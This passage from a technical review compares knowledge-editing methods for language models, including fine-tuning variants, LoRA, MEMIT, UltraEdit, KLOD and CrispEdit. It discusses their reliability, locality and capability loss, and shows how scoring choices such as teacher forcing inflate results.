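|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 100,000 | Token accuracy | 87.8 |
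| Gu and colleagues | 20,000 | Token accuracy | 90.1 |
| Gu and colleagues | 20,000 | Written answers, judged | 52.9 |
| Jeong and colleagues | 3,000 | Token accuracy | 63.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | 3,000 | Written answers | 34.9 |

The gap between 90.1 and 34.9 is about 55 points. Roughly half of it, the drop from 63.5 to 34.9, appears when the scoring changes but the number of edits stays the same. The rest must come from the data, the settings or the number of edits.

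Differences in the data are a plausible cause. Yang and colleagues used false answers for ZsRE so that the models couldn't know them in advance. Gu and colleagues probably used true ones, since their unedited GPT-J scored 27.2, close to the 26.4 that Meng and colleagues measured on real facts. A true answer is usually easier to teach, and the model may already know it. UltraEdit's running statistics also improve as edits arrive, so 3,000 edits may be too few for it to reach its best performance. But the number of edits can't be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues still found low reliability at 100,000.

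The papers hardly conflict on capability. Gu and colleagues found almost no loss on four benchmarks after 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, and the decline that Yang and colleagues observed began after that point. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate the edited models' performance at larger scales such as two million edits, and that they used the judging model only on ZsRE because of its cost. Their two-million-edit result therefore shows only that token accuracy stayed high on the edits, rewordings and unrelated questions. It is unknown whether the model could still write correct answers or do school mathematics.

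UltraEdit's task was harder, however. It processed edits in groups of 100 without returning to earlier groups, so two million edits took 20,000 successive updates. Yang and colleagues call their 100,000 edits sequential, but LocFT-BF trained on the whole set together, which is mass editing. The result shows that one matrix can hold 100,000 new answers, but not how well the model would keep them if they arrived in a thousand separate groups.

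### How fair the comparison was

Joint training is also the most serious objection to the 3,000-edit benchmark. LocFT-BF could return to every edit, while methods such as UltraEdit and RLEdit are built to process edits as a stream. Other papers use rules that put fine-tuning at a disadvantage. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues test every method on up to 6,000 edits, applied one at a time. Their fine-tuning baseline trains a new LoRA module for each edit and merges it into the model before the next. In the UltraEdit paper, the fine-tuning baseline scored 12.2 on ZsRE with Llama-3-8B, far below the unedited model's 36.8.

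A fairer test would give fine-tuning and the specialized editors the same access to the edits. MEMIT, for example, can solve for a whole set of edits in one operation, as Meng and colleagues did with 10,000 edits to GPT-J. The benchmark also predates the version of MEMIT that corrects its earlier edits at every step. That version held up much better over 10,000 edits than the one Yang and colleagues tested did over 3,000.

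The tuning was also uneven. Yang and colleagues chose LocFT-BF's location separately for each model, using ZsRE and three of the five capability benchmarks they later reported. For the other methods, they adjusted batch sizes but otherwise kept the published settings. The extra tuning can't explain LocFT-BF's lead in reliability, since almost any location would have given it a near-perfect score, and its reliability was just as high on the two datasets that weren't used in the search. The tuning may have helped with capability and generalization.

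Published settings can also suit one model and fail on another. On Qwen2.5-7B with ZsRE, Yang and colleagues measured AlphaEdit's reliability at 2.7, while Jeong and colleagues measured it at 42.8. Scoring accounts for some of the difference, but a gap this large may also mean that AlphaEdit is hard to configure, which would be a different problem from being unable to store the facts.

The rerun by Jeong and colleagues supports the ranking on reliability. With teacher forcing, LocFT-BF scored 99.9 on ZsRE with Llama-3-8B, compared with 83.4 for AlphaEdit and 63.5 for UltraEdit. LocFT-BF also left the model's capability score unchanged at 62.1 after the ZsRE edits.

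On CounterFact, however, LocFT-BF lowered Llama's capability score from 62.1 to 41.9 in the rerun. Yang and colleagues had found a loss of only 0.1 with the same method, model, dataset, number of edits and five benchmarks. Qwen's score fell less in the rerun, from 54.8 to 50.1. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the claim that LocFT-BF preserves general abilities is much better supported for ZsRE than for CounterFact.

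The main benchmark also leaves out locality. Yang and colleagues consider capability a more direct and rigorous test of damage to unrelated knowledge, but a capability test can easily miss damage to facts close to the edited ones. When Jeong and colleagues measured locality on CounterFact, LocFT-BF scored 1.9 out of 100 on Llama-3-8B.

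## LoRA and continued training on half a million Wikidata changes

LocFT-BF had all 100,000 edits from the start. *WikiBigEdit* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) instead gave five models about half a million facts in eight successive steps, and its fine-tuning runs never returned to an earlier step. LoRA did better than the specialized editors tested, but retrieval, which looks facts up without changing the model, did much better than LoRA.

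### From Wikidata revisions to questions

Thede and colleagues compared successive snapshots of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and collected the triples that had appeared or changed. A language model then turned each triple into a question with the object as its answer. This produced 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight steps, with about 26,000 in the first step and an average of about 63,000 per step.

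The language model also wrote the test questions. The team's slides, *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (2025), include this example:

| Test | Expected answer | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Dailai Dongzhu | Who is the sibling of Lady Zhurong? |
| Generalization | Dailai Dongzhu | Who is Lady Zhurong's sibling? |
| Persona | Dailai Dongzhu | So, do you know who Lady Zhurong's sibling is? |
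| Locality | Bao Xin | Who is Bao Zhong's sibling? |
| Two-step | Shu Han | What is the country of citizenship of the sibling of Lady Zhurong? |

The persona questions are rewordings in the style of a detective, a casual speaker, a pirate, a philosopher or a caveman. Two-step questions join two triples and leave out the entity that connects them. Gu and colleagues count 17,541 of them, far fewer than the other types.

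Some Wikidata changes fill in missing details and don't reflect a change in the world. In 2024, for example, someone added a detail about the family of Lady Zhurong, a character in a fourteenth-century Chinese novel. Thede and colleagues regard most of the entries as new facts, either because they are recent or because they are very specific, such as the spacing of the rails at Tire railway station. WikiBigEdit therefore mostly tests whether a method can add knowledge, and less often whether it can replace an old answer like "Tim Cook".

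Automatic question writing also introduces errors. One question in the slides is about the author of the modern pentathlon, with "Stasys Saparnis" as the expected answer. The two-step version implies that Saparnis competed for the Soviet Union, and Pierre de Coubertin is usually credited with inventing the sport, so the triple is probably about a book with that title. In the reworded version, the question becomes who created the modern pentathlon, and a model that answered Coubertin would be marked wrong.

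### How merging works

The five models were Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, Mistral-7b, Gemma-7b and xGen-7b. The specialized editors were ROME, MEMIT, WISE and R-ROME, a revision of ROME intended to prevent its collapse. Thede and colleagues compared them with three general methods:

- Plain LoRA trains a rank-4 adapter for ten epochs on the facts in one step, then continues training the same adapter on the next step.
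- Merged LoRA trains in the same way, but after each step it keeps only a quarter of the change.
- Retrieval stores every question and answer outside the model. For each new question, it finds the two most similar stored questions and puts them, with their answers, in front of the prompt.

Merging takes a weighted average of the weights before and after training on a step:

W_merged = 0.75 W_before + 0.25 W_trained

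Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and training on the first step moves it to 1.40. The merged weight is 0.75 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.40 = 1.10, and training on the second step starts from 1.10. If that training moves the weight to 0.70, the merged weight is 0.75 × 1.10 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 1.00.

If d₁ is the change that training makes in the first step, d₂ the change in the second, and so on, the weights after eight steps are

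W₈ = W₀ + 0.25 (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₈)

Changes repeated across many steps, such as learning to answer in the benchmark's style, can build up, but a change that serves only one fact usually occurs in one step, and merging keeps a quarter of it. We therefore expect merging to protect the model well but to store individual facts less firmly.

When Thede and colleagues set the weighting to keep half of each change instead of a quarter, the models learned more at first but declined more later, particularly on locality and two-step questions.

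### What happened over eight steps

When Llama-2-7b was updated one fact at a time, the accuracy of ROME, R-ROME and MEMIT fell to nearly zero within 250 updates. WISE did about as well as retrieval for the first few hundred updates, but by 10,000 it was no more accurate than the unedited model. It declined in the same way on Llama-3-8b and Mistral-7b.

The next table gives the results for the general methods, averaged over the five models and the eight steps. Each step was scored after the model had trained on it.

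| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Persona | Two-step | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.4 | 43.3 | 37.7 | 40.1 | 45.0 |
| Plain LoRA | 52.8 | 47.2 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 37.7 |
| Merged LoRA | 63.3 | 58.3 | 53.2 | 47.4 | 55.7 |
| Retrieval | 97.1 | 84.3 | 72.6 | 48.6 | 54.1 |

Locality here is accuracy on unrelated questions, as on ZsRE.

Plain LoRA worked well for roughly the first 100,000 updates, but it kept forgetting earlier steps, and its accuracy eventually fell to the unedited model's level or below, a decline the averages don't show. Its average reliability was 63.1 on Llama-2-7b but 29.2 on Mistral-7b, almost 20 points below the unedited Mistral. Raising the rank from 4 to 64 made every measure worse and broke Mistral completely.

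Merged LoRA started more slowly than plain LoRA, but overtook it after about 100,000 updates and then stayed fairly level. It scored 61.8 on Mistral. Training on later steps even improved its answers to questions from earlier steps.

Retrieval had the highest score on everything except locality, where merged LoRA scored higher on four of the five models. But retrieval's lead on two-step questions was only about one point. Those questions don't name the connecting entity, so a search for similar questions often misses the facts needed to answer them. The search found the first fact less than half the time and both facts only about 10% of the time. Even with both facts in the prompt, the models seldom combined them.

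Retrieval also became less accurate on reworded questions from earlier steps as the store filled with similar entries. The longer prompts and the search roughly doubled inference time, while LoRA barely changed it.

### How much of the gain came from new facts

Merged LoRA's reliability of 63.3 is the best result here without retrieval, but it is low for a method meant to keep a model current, especially since the models had trained on these exact questions ten times. The unedited models scored 45.4, so merged LoRA closed about a third of the gap to a perfect score, while retrieval closed about 95%.

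The starting score is suspiciously high for such obscure and recent facts. Thede and colleagues built their experiments on the EasyEdit library, which normally scores answers token by token, so credit for partly correct answers may be part of the reason.

The 17.9-point reliability gain with merged LoRA may also overstate how much the model learned from the new facts. Accuracy on unrelated questions (locality) rose by 10.7 points, probably because the model had practiced the question format, as on ZsRE. If that practice raised reliability by the same amount, only about 7 points of the gain came from the new facts.

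This estimate is rough, because practice with the format may help more with facts a model has partly learned than with facts it was not trained on. Still, it is consistent with how merging changes the weights, and it would also explain why later training improved earlier answers.

With plain LoRA, reliability rose by 7.4 points and locality fell by 7.3. Plain LoRA may have stored more of the facts than merged LoRA did but damaged others in the process.

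### Whether the editors had a fair chance

LoRA had a large advantage over the editors because it trained on all the facts in each step together, passing over tens of thousands of them ten times, while the editors had to apply their updates one after another. AdaLoRA, a close relative, almost completely failed when Yang and colleagues trained it on one edit at a time.

Thede and colleagues partly addressed the problem by giving MEMIT the first 10,000 updates in batches of different sizes. With batches of 1,000 or 5,000, MEMIT performed well on the first batch but collapsed on later ones. With all 10,000 in a single batch, it did not collapse, but the edited model was still less accurate than the unedited one.

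So MEMIT didn't fail only because it received updates one at a time. But the single-batch result is hard to reconcile with the MEMIT paper, in which MEMIT learned 96.7% of 10,000 ZsRE edits to GPT-J in one operation. The model and settings were different, though. MEMIT also handles multiple edits to the same subject badly, and real Wikidata revisions may well include many such edits.

The experiment also did not include retraining at each step on all the facts collected so far, which might have prevented most of the forgetting. With eight equal steps, this would require processing only 4.5 times as many examples.

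The absence of AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit is a more serious gap. Gu et al. and Ma et al. later ran these editors on WikiBigEdit in batches of 100, and Ma et al. added StableEdit. The table compares the editors' reliability with that of merged LoRA. The number before each arrow is the unedited model's score.

| Method | Updates | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 17,000 | 24.9 → 63.2 | 39.1 → 0.0 |
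| RLEdit | 17,000 | 24.9 → 75.4 | 39.1 → 57.6 |
| UltraEdit | 17,000 | 24.9 → 79.6 | 39.1 → 76.0 |
| UltraEdit | 500,000 | 24.9 → 69.0 | 39.1 → 71.8 |
| StableEdit | 500,000 | 24.9 → 72.4 | 39.1 → 74.5 |
| Merged LoRA | 506,000 | 46.9 → 64.8 | 48.8 → 61.8 |

After half a million updates, UltraEdit and StableEdit both outperformed merged LoRA, even though they processed the facts in much smaller groups. StableEdit's locality was 53.8 on Llama and 56.5 on Mistral, close to merged LoRA's 58.2 and 54.7. So at this scale, simple fine-tuning beats the specialized editors that Thede and colleagues tested, but probably not the newest ones.

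I would not read much into the exact margins, because the unedited scores differ by 10 to 22 points between the two sets of experiments, so the model versions, prompts or scoring must differ. Gu and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3. The unedited scores listed beside the 500,000-update results come from the smaller sample. Merged LoRA's figure is an average over the eight steps, each scored soon after training.

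An editor can also score high on reliability and still damage the model. AlphaEdit's reliability on Llama was 63.2, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell from 26.4 to 0.01. UltraEdit did better, scoring 35.6 on those questions after 17,000 updates, but Yang and colleagues saw general capability decline after slightly more UltraEdit updates on ZsRE.

The newer editors have not been compared with a strong fine-tuning baseline on WikiBigEdit at this scale, either. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, fine-tuning scored 13.0 on Llama after 17,000 updates, about half the unedited model's score.

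### An earlier comparison with dated facts

LoRA had already outperformed MEMIT on a smaller set of real changes. In *Time Sensitive Knowledge Editing through Efficient Finetuning*, Ge, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) introduced ChronoEdit, a dataset of about 15,000 facts from Apple's knowledge graph that became true after the start of 2022. For their main comparison, they updated LLaMA-7B with 1,388 changed facts from seven relations.

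They trained the model on questions but tested reliability by having it complete sentences, so it had to use each fact in a new format. They measured generalization as accuracy on reworded questions.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | GPU minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 84.7 | 71.8 | – | 136 |
| LoRA on attention | 43.7 | 45.0 | 46.5 | 31 |
| LoRA on MLPs | 98.8 | 97.0 | 55.7 | 23 |
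| LoRA on both | 99.0 | 97.3 | 54.1 | 39 |
| Full fine-tuning | 99.0 | 98.9 | 45.3 | 93 |

LoRA on the MLPs learned more of the facts than MEMIT in about a sixth of the time. It also kept locality about ten points higher than full fine-tuning. But Ge and colleagues did not report locality for MEMIT or for the unedited model, so the results don't show whether LoRA did less damage than MEMIT.

The wider set of 13 relations included both changed facts and new facts, which had no earlier answer to replace. LoRA's reliability was 95.0 on the changed facts and 94.9 on the new ones. Directly training the MLPs in the last five layers gave 81.5 and 58.4. Much of the drop on new facts came from those about which team a player belonged to. Adding facts is especially relevant to WikiBigEdit, since most of its entries are new facts.

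The weak result for attention may be specific to LLaMA-7B, because LoRA on attention alone gave a reliability of 98.9 on Falcon-7B and 99.2 on Mistral-7B.

### How much a LoRA adapter can store

Plain LoRA's decline after 100,000 updates might suggest that a small adapter fills up. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much an adapter can store directly by training adapters on sequences of random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn. A sequence of 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries 704 bits of information. If the trained model can encode it in 200 bits, training must have stored the other 504.

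In a model with 2.2 million weights, LoRA stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Storage per parameter rose with rank, from 2.4 bits at rank 1 to 3.4 at rank 16. At about the same adapter size, LoRA stored 3.06 bits per parameter on the MLPs and 2.03 on attention. The difference was larger on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where LoRA stored 2.27 bits per parameter on the MLPs and 0.53 on attention.

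These figures allow a rough estimate of whether an adapter could hold WikiBigEdit. A rank-4 adapter on all the MLP matrices of Llama-3-8B would have about 7.1 million trainable numbers. At 2.0 to 3.4 bits each, it could hold 14 to 24 million bits, or 28 to 48 bits for each of the 506,035 facts. A token picked at random from Llama-3's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits to store, and an answer token usually takes far fewer because the question narrows the choice. Half a million short answers might therefore just fit, and a single step of 63,000 should fit easily.

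Limited adapter capacity is therefore unlikely to explain most of the forgetting. The rank-64 results also suggest this, because the larger adapter had more capacity but forgot more. A more likely cause is training on each step in turn without revisiting earlier ones. The capacity estimate is limited, however, because Tan and colleagues measured exact recall of random sequences, not the ability to answer reworded questions.

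### New facts learned and old ones lost

An adapter can also do harm long before it is full. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter on the MLPs of Llama-3.1-8B with between 1 and 3,000 facts the model did not know. The adapter learned every fact in the 500-fact set and 98% of the 3,000-fact set. By the same rough calculation, it had more than 1,000 bits for each of the 3,000 facts.

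Pletenev and colleagues checked whether training damaged the model's existing knowledge by asking it 21,036 questions before and after, using ten prompts for each question. Before training, the model answered 2,732 of the questions correctly with all ten prompts. The next table shows how many of those it could no longer answer with any prompt. In some runs, the researchers had added facts the model already knew to the training set to protect its existing knowledge.

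| New facts | Known facts added per new fact | Always right before, never right after | Share of the 2,732 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0 | 409 | 15% |
| 100 | 0 | 314 | 11% |
| 500 | 1 | 802 | 29% |
| 500 | 10 | 1,134 | 42% |

Training on ten facts did more damage than training on a hundred, so these results don't show a single safe number of facts. With only ten facts, every epoch consists of one small batch, and the model started giving a few answers far too often. In the ten-fact runs with either no known facts or one known fact per new fact, it answered "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times. The original model declined to answer about 15% of the questions, but after training on ten or more facts it almost never declined.

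Adding known facts helped less than it had for Gangadhar and Stratos, whose model learned nearly every edit when trained on 20 unrelated facts for each one. With 500 new facts, adding ten known facts for each instead of one increased the number of complete losses. With 3,000 new facts, the same mixture reduced the overall rate at which answers got worse from 0.235 to 0.149, but the model learned only 48% of the new facts, so some of the apparent protection may have come from learning less.

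## What the scores leave out: free generation and damage to related facts

Few comparisons between fine-tuning and specialized editors check for damage as directly as Pletenev and colleagues did. Many give the model parts of the correct answer as it answers. Some also judge side effects by benchmark averages, which can stay level even when the model loses nearly all the facts most closely related to the edited ones.

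### What teacher forcing hides

Suppose we edit a model to say that Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen won the first Nobel Prize in physics, and each of his names is one token. When it generates freely, the edited model would begin its answer with "Max". Under teacher forcing, the scoring program marks that token wrong and then continues as if the model had written "Wilhelm". The model then predicts "Conrad" after "Wilhelm" and "Röntgen" after "Wilhelm Conrad", so it scores two out of three, although a user would have read "Max Planck".

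Token accuracy also understates how often a model gets a whole answer wrong. A model with 90% token accuracy gets each token right 90% of the time when shown the correct preceding tokens. If the errors are independent, it will write only 73% of three-token answers and 35% of ten-token answers correctly.

The program also stops after the third token, so it can't detect a model that keeps writing after it has given the answer. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with this same question, in which an edited model wrote Röntgen's full name over and over, an answer that teacher forcing would score as fully correct.

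Several members of that team later developed LocFT-BF. For the earlier paper, the team built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and edited each model only on the questions it had answered wrongly. They also used ZsRE and CounterFact. They tested six methods on three models, making one edit at a time and restoring the weights after each.

They scored every edit in two ways. The conventional way used the bare question, teacher forcing and credit for each matching token. For the realistic way, they put "Please answer the question" in front, let the model write until it produced a period, a line break or an end marker, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the result. These are the average reliability scores over all models and datasets:

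| Method | Conventional scoring | Free generation |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 66.2 |
| R-ROME | 94.0 | 73.1 |
| MEMIT | 94.5 | 72.5 |
| MEND (two models) | 93.4 | 46.6 |
| WISE | 93.0 | 16.5 |
| GRACE | 99.5 | 2.0 |

Fine-tuning lost about 34 points on single edits, compared with 21 for R-ROME and 22 for MEMIT, and fell from first place to third. It lost far less than the two editors that keep a side memory. GRACE applies an edit only when the input closely matches a past edit, so adding an instruction is often enough to prevent the edit from being applied.

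### Where the points go

Yang and colleagues changed the scoring one step at a time on a sample of 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama-3-8B. Each row below adds a change to the row above it.

| Scoring | FT-M | R-ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
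| Judge instead of partial credit | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

For FT-M, R-ROME and MEMIT, the largest loss comes from the last step. The edited models often wrote the right answer and then repeated it, added something irrelevant or contradicted themselves. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one wrote "April 1st" and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". The judge's instructions count a repeated answer as wrong, a stricter standard than many users would apply.

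Without the instruction, stopping was an even bigger problem for fine-tuning. FT-M scored 100 when the program cut its answers at the correct length, but 20.2 when generation ran until the model stopped. Under that second condition, R-ROME scored 47.8 and MEMIT scored 46.1.

The likely cause of this weakness is a missing end marker. Ordinary fine-tuning puts one after each answer, but editing software usually leaves it out, as Yang and colleagues explain in the later LocFT-BF paper. A model trained on "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" alone learns to produce the name but gets no practice in stopping after it. Yang and colleagues added the marker for every method they tested, and LocFT-BF's reliability in free generation was then about 99. Much of fine-tuning's apparent failure in the earlier tests may therefore have come from this omission.

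### A thousand edits in a row

The ranking of the methods changed when Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another to the same model. In free generation, FT-M averaged 40.5 across the three models, WISE 10.9 and GRACE 1.8, while R-ROME and MEMIT scored about 0.1 and MEND scored 0. The paper reports a 9.3% average for "all methods except FT-M", but its results show that this figure includes FT-M. Without FT-M, the average is about 3%.

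Batching the edits helped MEMIT, which did best with all of them in one batch. Even so, no method reached 30% after 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B at any batch size tested. FT-M did worse as its batches grew. One might expect the opposite from LocFT-BF, but these runs did not return to earlier batches.

So fine-tuning lost more than the best editors on single edits and much less over a long series, even in the depth-first form that later work showed to be a poor choice. But it did heavy damage to other facts while keeping its edits. The next table gives FT-M's locality after the same 1,000 edits.

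| Model | Conventional scoring | Free generation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 42.0 | 7.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.3 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.7 | 0.4 |

Teacher forcing hid both failed edits and damage to unrelated answers. One edited Llama-3-8B still gave 23% of its new answers but almost none of its old answers to unrelated questions.

Even a single edit can damage other facts. After one CounterFact edit to Llama-3-8B, FT-M's locality was 24.3 with conventional scoring and 13.8 in free generation, while R-ROME scored 93.1 and 84.5. FT-M did much better on the other two models tested, so the result depends heavily on the model or the settings.

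### Neighboring facts after 3,000 edits

When Jeong and colleagues reran LocFT-BF alongside several specialized editors, they measured locality by counting how often the model's top prediction on an unrelated prompt was the same before and after editing. These are the CounterFact results for Llama-3-8B after 3,000 edits, scored with teacher forcing:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Capability |
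|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.9 | 1.2 | 100.0 | 62.1 |
| ROME | 15.4 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 17.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 59.4 | 15.8 | 25.5 |
| UltraEdit | 35.9 | 18.8 | 6.4 | 60.8 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |

LocFT-BF learned almost every edit but also changed the model's top prediction on 98% of the neighboring prompts. Its locality was consistently low, averaging 1.89 across three runs with different random seeds. On ZsRE, where the unrelated questions are less similar to the edits, its locality was 51.2.

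No specialized editor in the table is a safe alternative. AlphaEdit had the highest locality of the four methods, but it cut the model's capability score by more than half. On Qwen2.5-7B, its locality fell to 0.07 and its reliability to 0.

After editing with UltraEdit, the model's capability score fell by only 1.3 points, but its predictions changed on nearly 94% of neighboring prompts. The capability score that Yang and colleagues used in place of locality doesn't detect this kind of damage.

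Jeong and colleagues checked how often the model gave an edit's new answer for its neighbors too, as if every university near Gazi University had moved to Glasgow. They tested a variant of their own method whose locality was 2.0, close to LocFT-BF's. Of the 98 points of lost locality, 19 came from predictions that switched to the corresponding edit's new answer, and 79 came from other changes. Some of those 79 points may also be leakage between edits, because many CounterFact edits share a relation and the prediction for a neighbor could have switched to a different edit's answer.

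On ZsRE, switches to the edit's own answer accounted for only 0.1 of the 49 lost points.

### Why the capability results disagree

The appendices of the two papers don't establish why LocFT-BF lost 20 capability points on CounterFact in the rerun but almost none in the original tests.

Jeong and colleagues used the official LocFT-BF code and trained the same matrix. They made 25 passes over the edits in batches of 100, for a total of 750 weight updates, with a learning rate of 0.0005. The appendix of the original paper gives neither a learning rate nor a number of passes, so these settings can't be compared with the original ones.

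The benchmarks were probably also run differently, since the unedited model scored 57.3 in one paper and 62.1 in the other.

A missing end marker is a less likely cause. Jeong and colleagues also let the edited models write freely on 500 CounterFact prompts, cut each output at the first period or line break, and required an exact match. LocFT-BF scored 99.8 and AlphaEdit scored 66.6. LocFT-BF could not have scored that high if its answers usually ran on. On reworded prompts, the two were nearly equal, at 53.0 and 52.2.

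A third group, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), reported results closer to the original ones in *CrispEdit*. They also made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B with LocFT-BF. The model's MMLU score went from 69.5 to 69.4 and its GSM8K score from 73.5 to 74.0. Scores on a test of following instructions and a set of science questions fell by four to six points. They used only 200 questions per benchmark, so differences of a few points could be chance, but a general collapse would have been obvious.

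The large capability loss may therefore occur only in some settings. The damage to neighboring facts is harder to dismiss, since LocFT-BF also had low locality in tests by Ikram and colleagues.

### KLOD: stopping early and preserving the alternatives

Jeong and colleagues trace the damage to the standard loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token. A model that always writes its most probable token will choose the correct one whenever p is above 0.5. But the loss keeps falling as p rises from 0.85 to 0.99 to 0.999, so training continues to strengthen an answer the model would already give.

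The loss also depends only on p, so training can either raise the new answer's score or lower the scores of all the alternatives. The loss doesn't limit how the alternatives change relative to one another.

Their method, KLOD, trains the same matrix as LocFT-BF in the same breadth-first order but replaces the loss with three terms:

L = L_odds + 0.6 L_nt + 1.2 L_prefix

L_odds pushes each answer token only until it reaches a probability of 0.85. It uses the log-odds of the token, log(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 at a probability of 0.5 and 1.73 at 0.85:

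L_odds = max(0, 1.73 − log(p / (1 − p)))

Below the threshold, this term raises the token's score at a constant rate. The standard loss raises it at a rate of 1 − p, which is 0.2 when p is 0.8 and never quite reaches zero. KLOD gives each token in the answer its own threshold, so training can stop on an easy token while it continues on a hard one.

L_nt preserves the relative probabilities of all the other tokens. Suppose that before the Apple edit, the model divides the probability it doesn't give to "John" into 80% for "Tim", 10% for "Steve" and 10% for everything else. After the edit, "John" has 85%. The penalty is zero if the remaining 15% is divided in the same proportions (12%, 1.5% and 1.5%), and it grows as the proportions change.

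L_prefix does the same for the words of the prompt. After "The chief executive of", the model's next-word predictions should stay as they were. Here the term covers every token because none of them needs to change.

Gangadhar and Stratos protected other facts by adding examples of them to the training data. KLOD uses only the original model's predictions on the text of the edits, so it needs no extra facts. Computing those predictions increased the time per edit from 0.16 to 0.37 seconds on CounterFact with Llama-3-8B.

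The table compares the two losses after 3,000 edits. Reliability stayed above 99 throughout.

| Dataset and model | Locality: LocFT-BF / KLOD | Generalization: LocFT-BF / KLOD |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, Llama | 1.9 / 44.8 | 55.8 / 47.4 |
| CounterFact, Qwen | 8.1 / 29.5 | 55.2 / 68.1 |
| ZsRE, Llama | 51.2 / 86.5 | 89.2 / 86.9 |
| ZsRE, Qwen | 68.7 / 78.5 | 88.6 / 87.9 |
| WikiBigEdit, Llama | 35.2 / 56.3 | 96.2 / 93.1 |

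KLOD also kept Llama's capability score at 60.8 on CounterFact. The large gain in locality there came with a drop of about eight points in generalization, but an operator can choose a different balance by changing the threshold. Raising it from 0.85 to almost 1 increased generalization to 62.4 and reduced locality to 19.5. Both scores are better than LocFT-BF's, so a weaker edit can't fully explain the improvement.

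Removing parts of the loss supports this. On CounterFact with Llama, the threshold alone gave a locality of 2.0. Adding L_nt raised it to 41.3, while adding L_prefix instead raised it to 9.2. Either addition restored capability to almost 61, which is further evidence that a good capability score is a poor indicator of whether neighboring facts are intact. On ZsRE, adding either term alone raised locality from 51 to about 82.

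Leaving the new answer out of L_nt also raised locality on CounterFact from 32.9 to 41.3. When the term covered every token at the answer positions, it opposed the edit.

KLOD kept this advantage with far more edits. After 150,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, its locality was around 60, compared with about 30 for LocFT-BF and 10 for UltraEdit. KLOD's reliability was still around 90.

These are large improvements over a very poor starting point. With KLOD, more than half of the model's top predictions on CounterFact's neighboring prompts still changed. On Qwen, this was already true after 500 edits, when locality was 44.9. Even a few hundred corrections in one narrow field could therefore damage related facts.

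### CrispEdit: training in directions that matter little elsewhere

KLOD restricts what the model predicts on the edited prompts. Like AlphaEdit, CrispEdit restricts the directions in which the weights can move, but it chooses those directions by their effect on the model's final predictions.

Ikram and colleagues start from a sample of ordinary text that stands for the abilities they want to keep. Around the original weights, some changes raise the loss on this text steeply and others hardly affect it. A matrix G describes this curvature, and the aim is to learn the edits while keeping the following quantity small:

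(θ − θ₀)ᵀ G (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the original weights and θ the edited ones. G would have a row and a column for every weight, making it too large to store, so two smaller matrices approximate it for each layer. One describes which directions the layer's inputs use, much like MEMIT's C, and the other describes which directions in the layer's output affect the final prediction. The estimated curvature for an input direction paired with an output direction is the product of their values in the two matrices.

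Suppose that two input directions have strengths of 10 and 0.1, and two output directions have strengths of 5 and 0.01. The four combinations have these curvatures:

| | Output direction: 5 | Output direction: 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Input direction: 10 | 50 | 0.1 |
| Input direction: 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |

With a cutoff of 1, CrispEdit blocks only the combination with a curvature of 50. AlphaEdit uses only the inputs, so it would block everything in the first row, including a change that barely affects the model's predictions. At each training step, CrispEdit computes the ordinary gradient for a mini-batch of edits, removes the blocked combinations from it, and updates the weights with the rest.

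The paper uses the same reasoning to prove that CrispEdit can make every change in AlphaEdit's ideal null space. Such a change leaves the layer's output the same for every input in the sample, so later layers receive the same inputs as before. The final predictions therefore stay the same, and the curvature in that direction is zero, which is why CrispEdit allows the change.

The paper describes AlphaEdit's set of permitted changes as strictly smaller, but the proof also allows the two sets to be equal. The proof also applies to exact null spaces, while both methods use approximate ones in practice. A larger set makes the edits easier to fit, so the operator has less reason to loosen the constraint, but it does not itself protect the model better.

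### How CrispEdit compares with fine-tuning

Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, training W_out in five layers. They scored the answers with teacher forcing and also in free generation, with and without an instruction, using the procedure from the *Mirage* paper. This table gives reliability on ZsRE, with the GSM8K score as a sign of general damage:

| Method | Teacher forcing | Free, with instruction | Free, no instruction | GSM8K |
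|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 25.7 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 73.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.1 | 46.8 | 9.9 | 50.0 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 79.7 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 6.5 |
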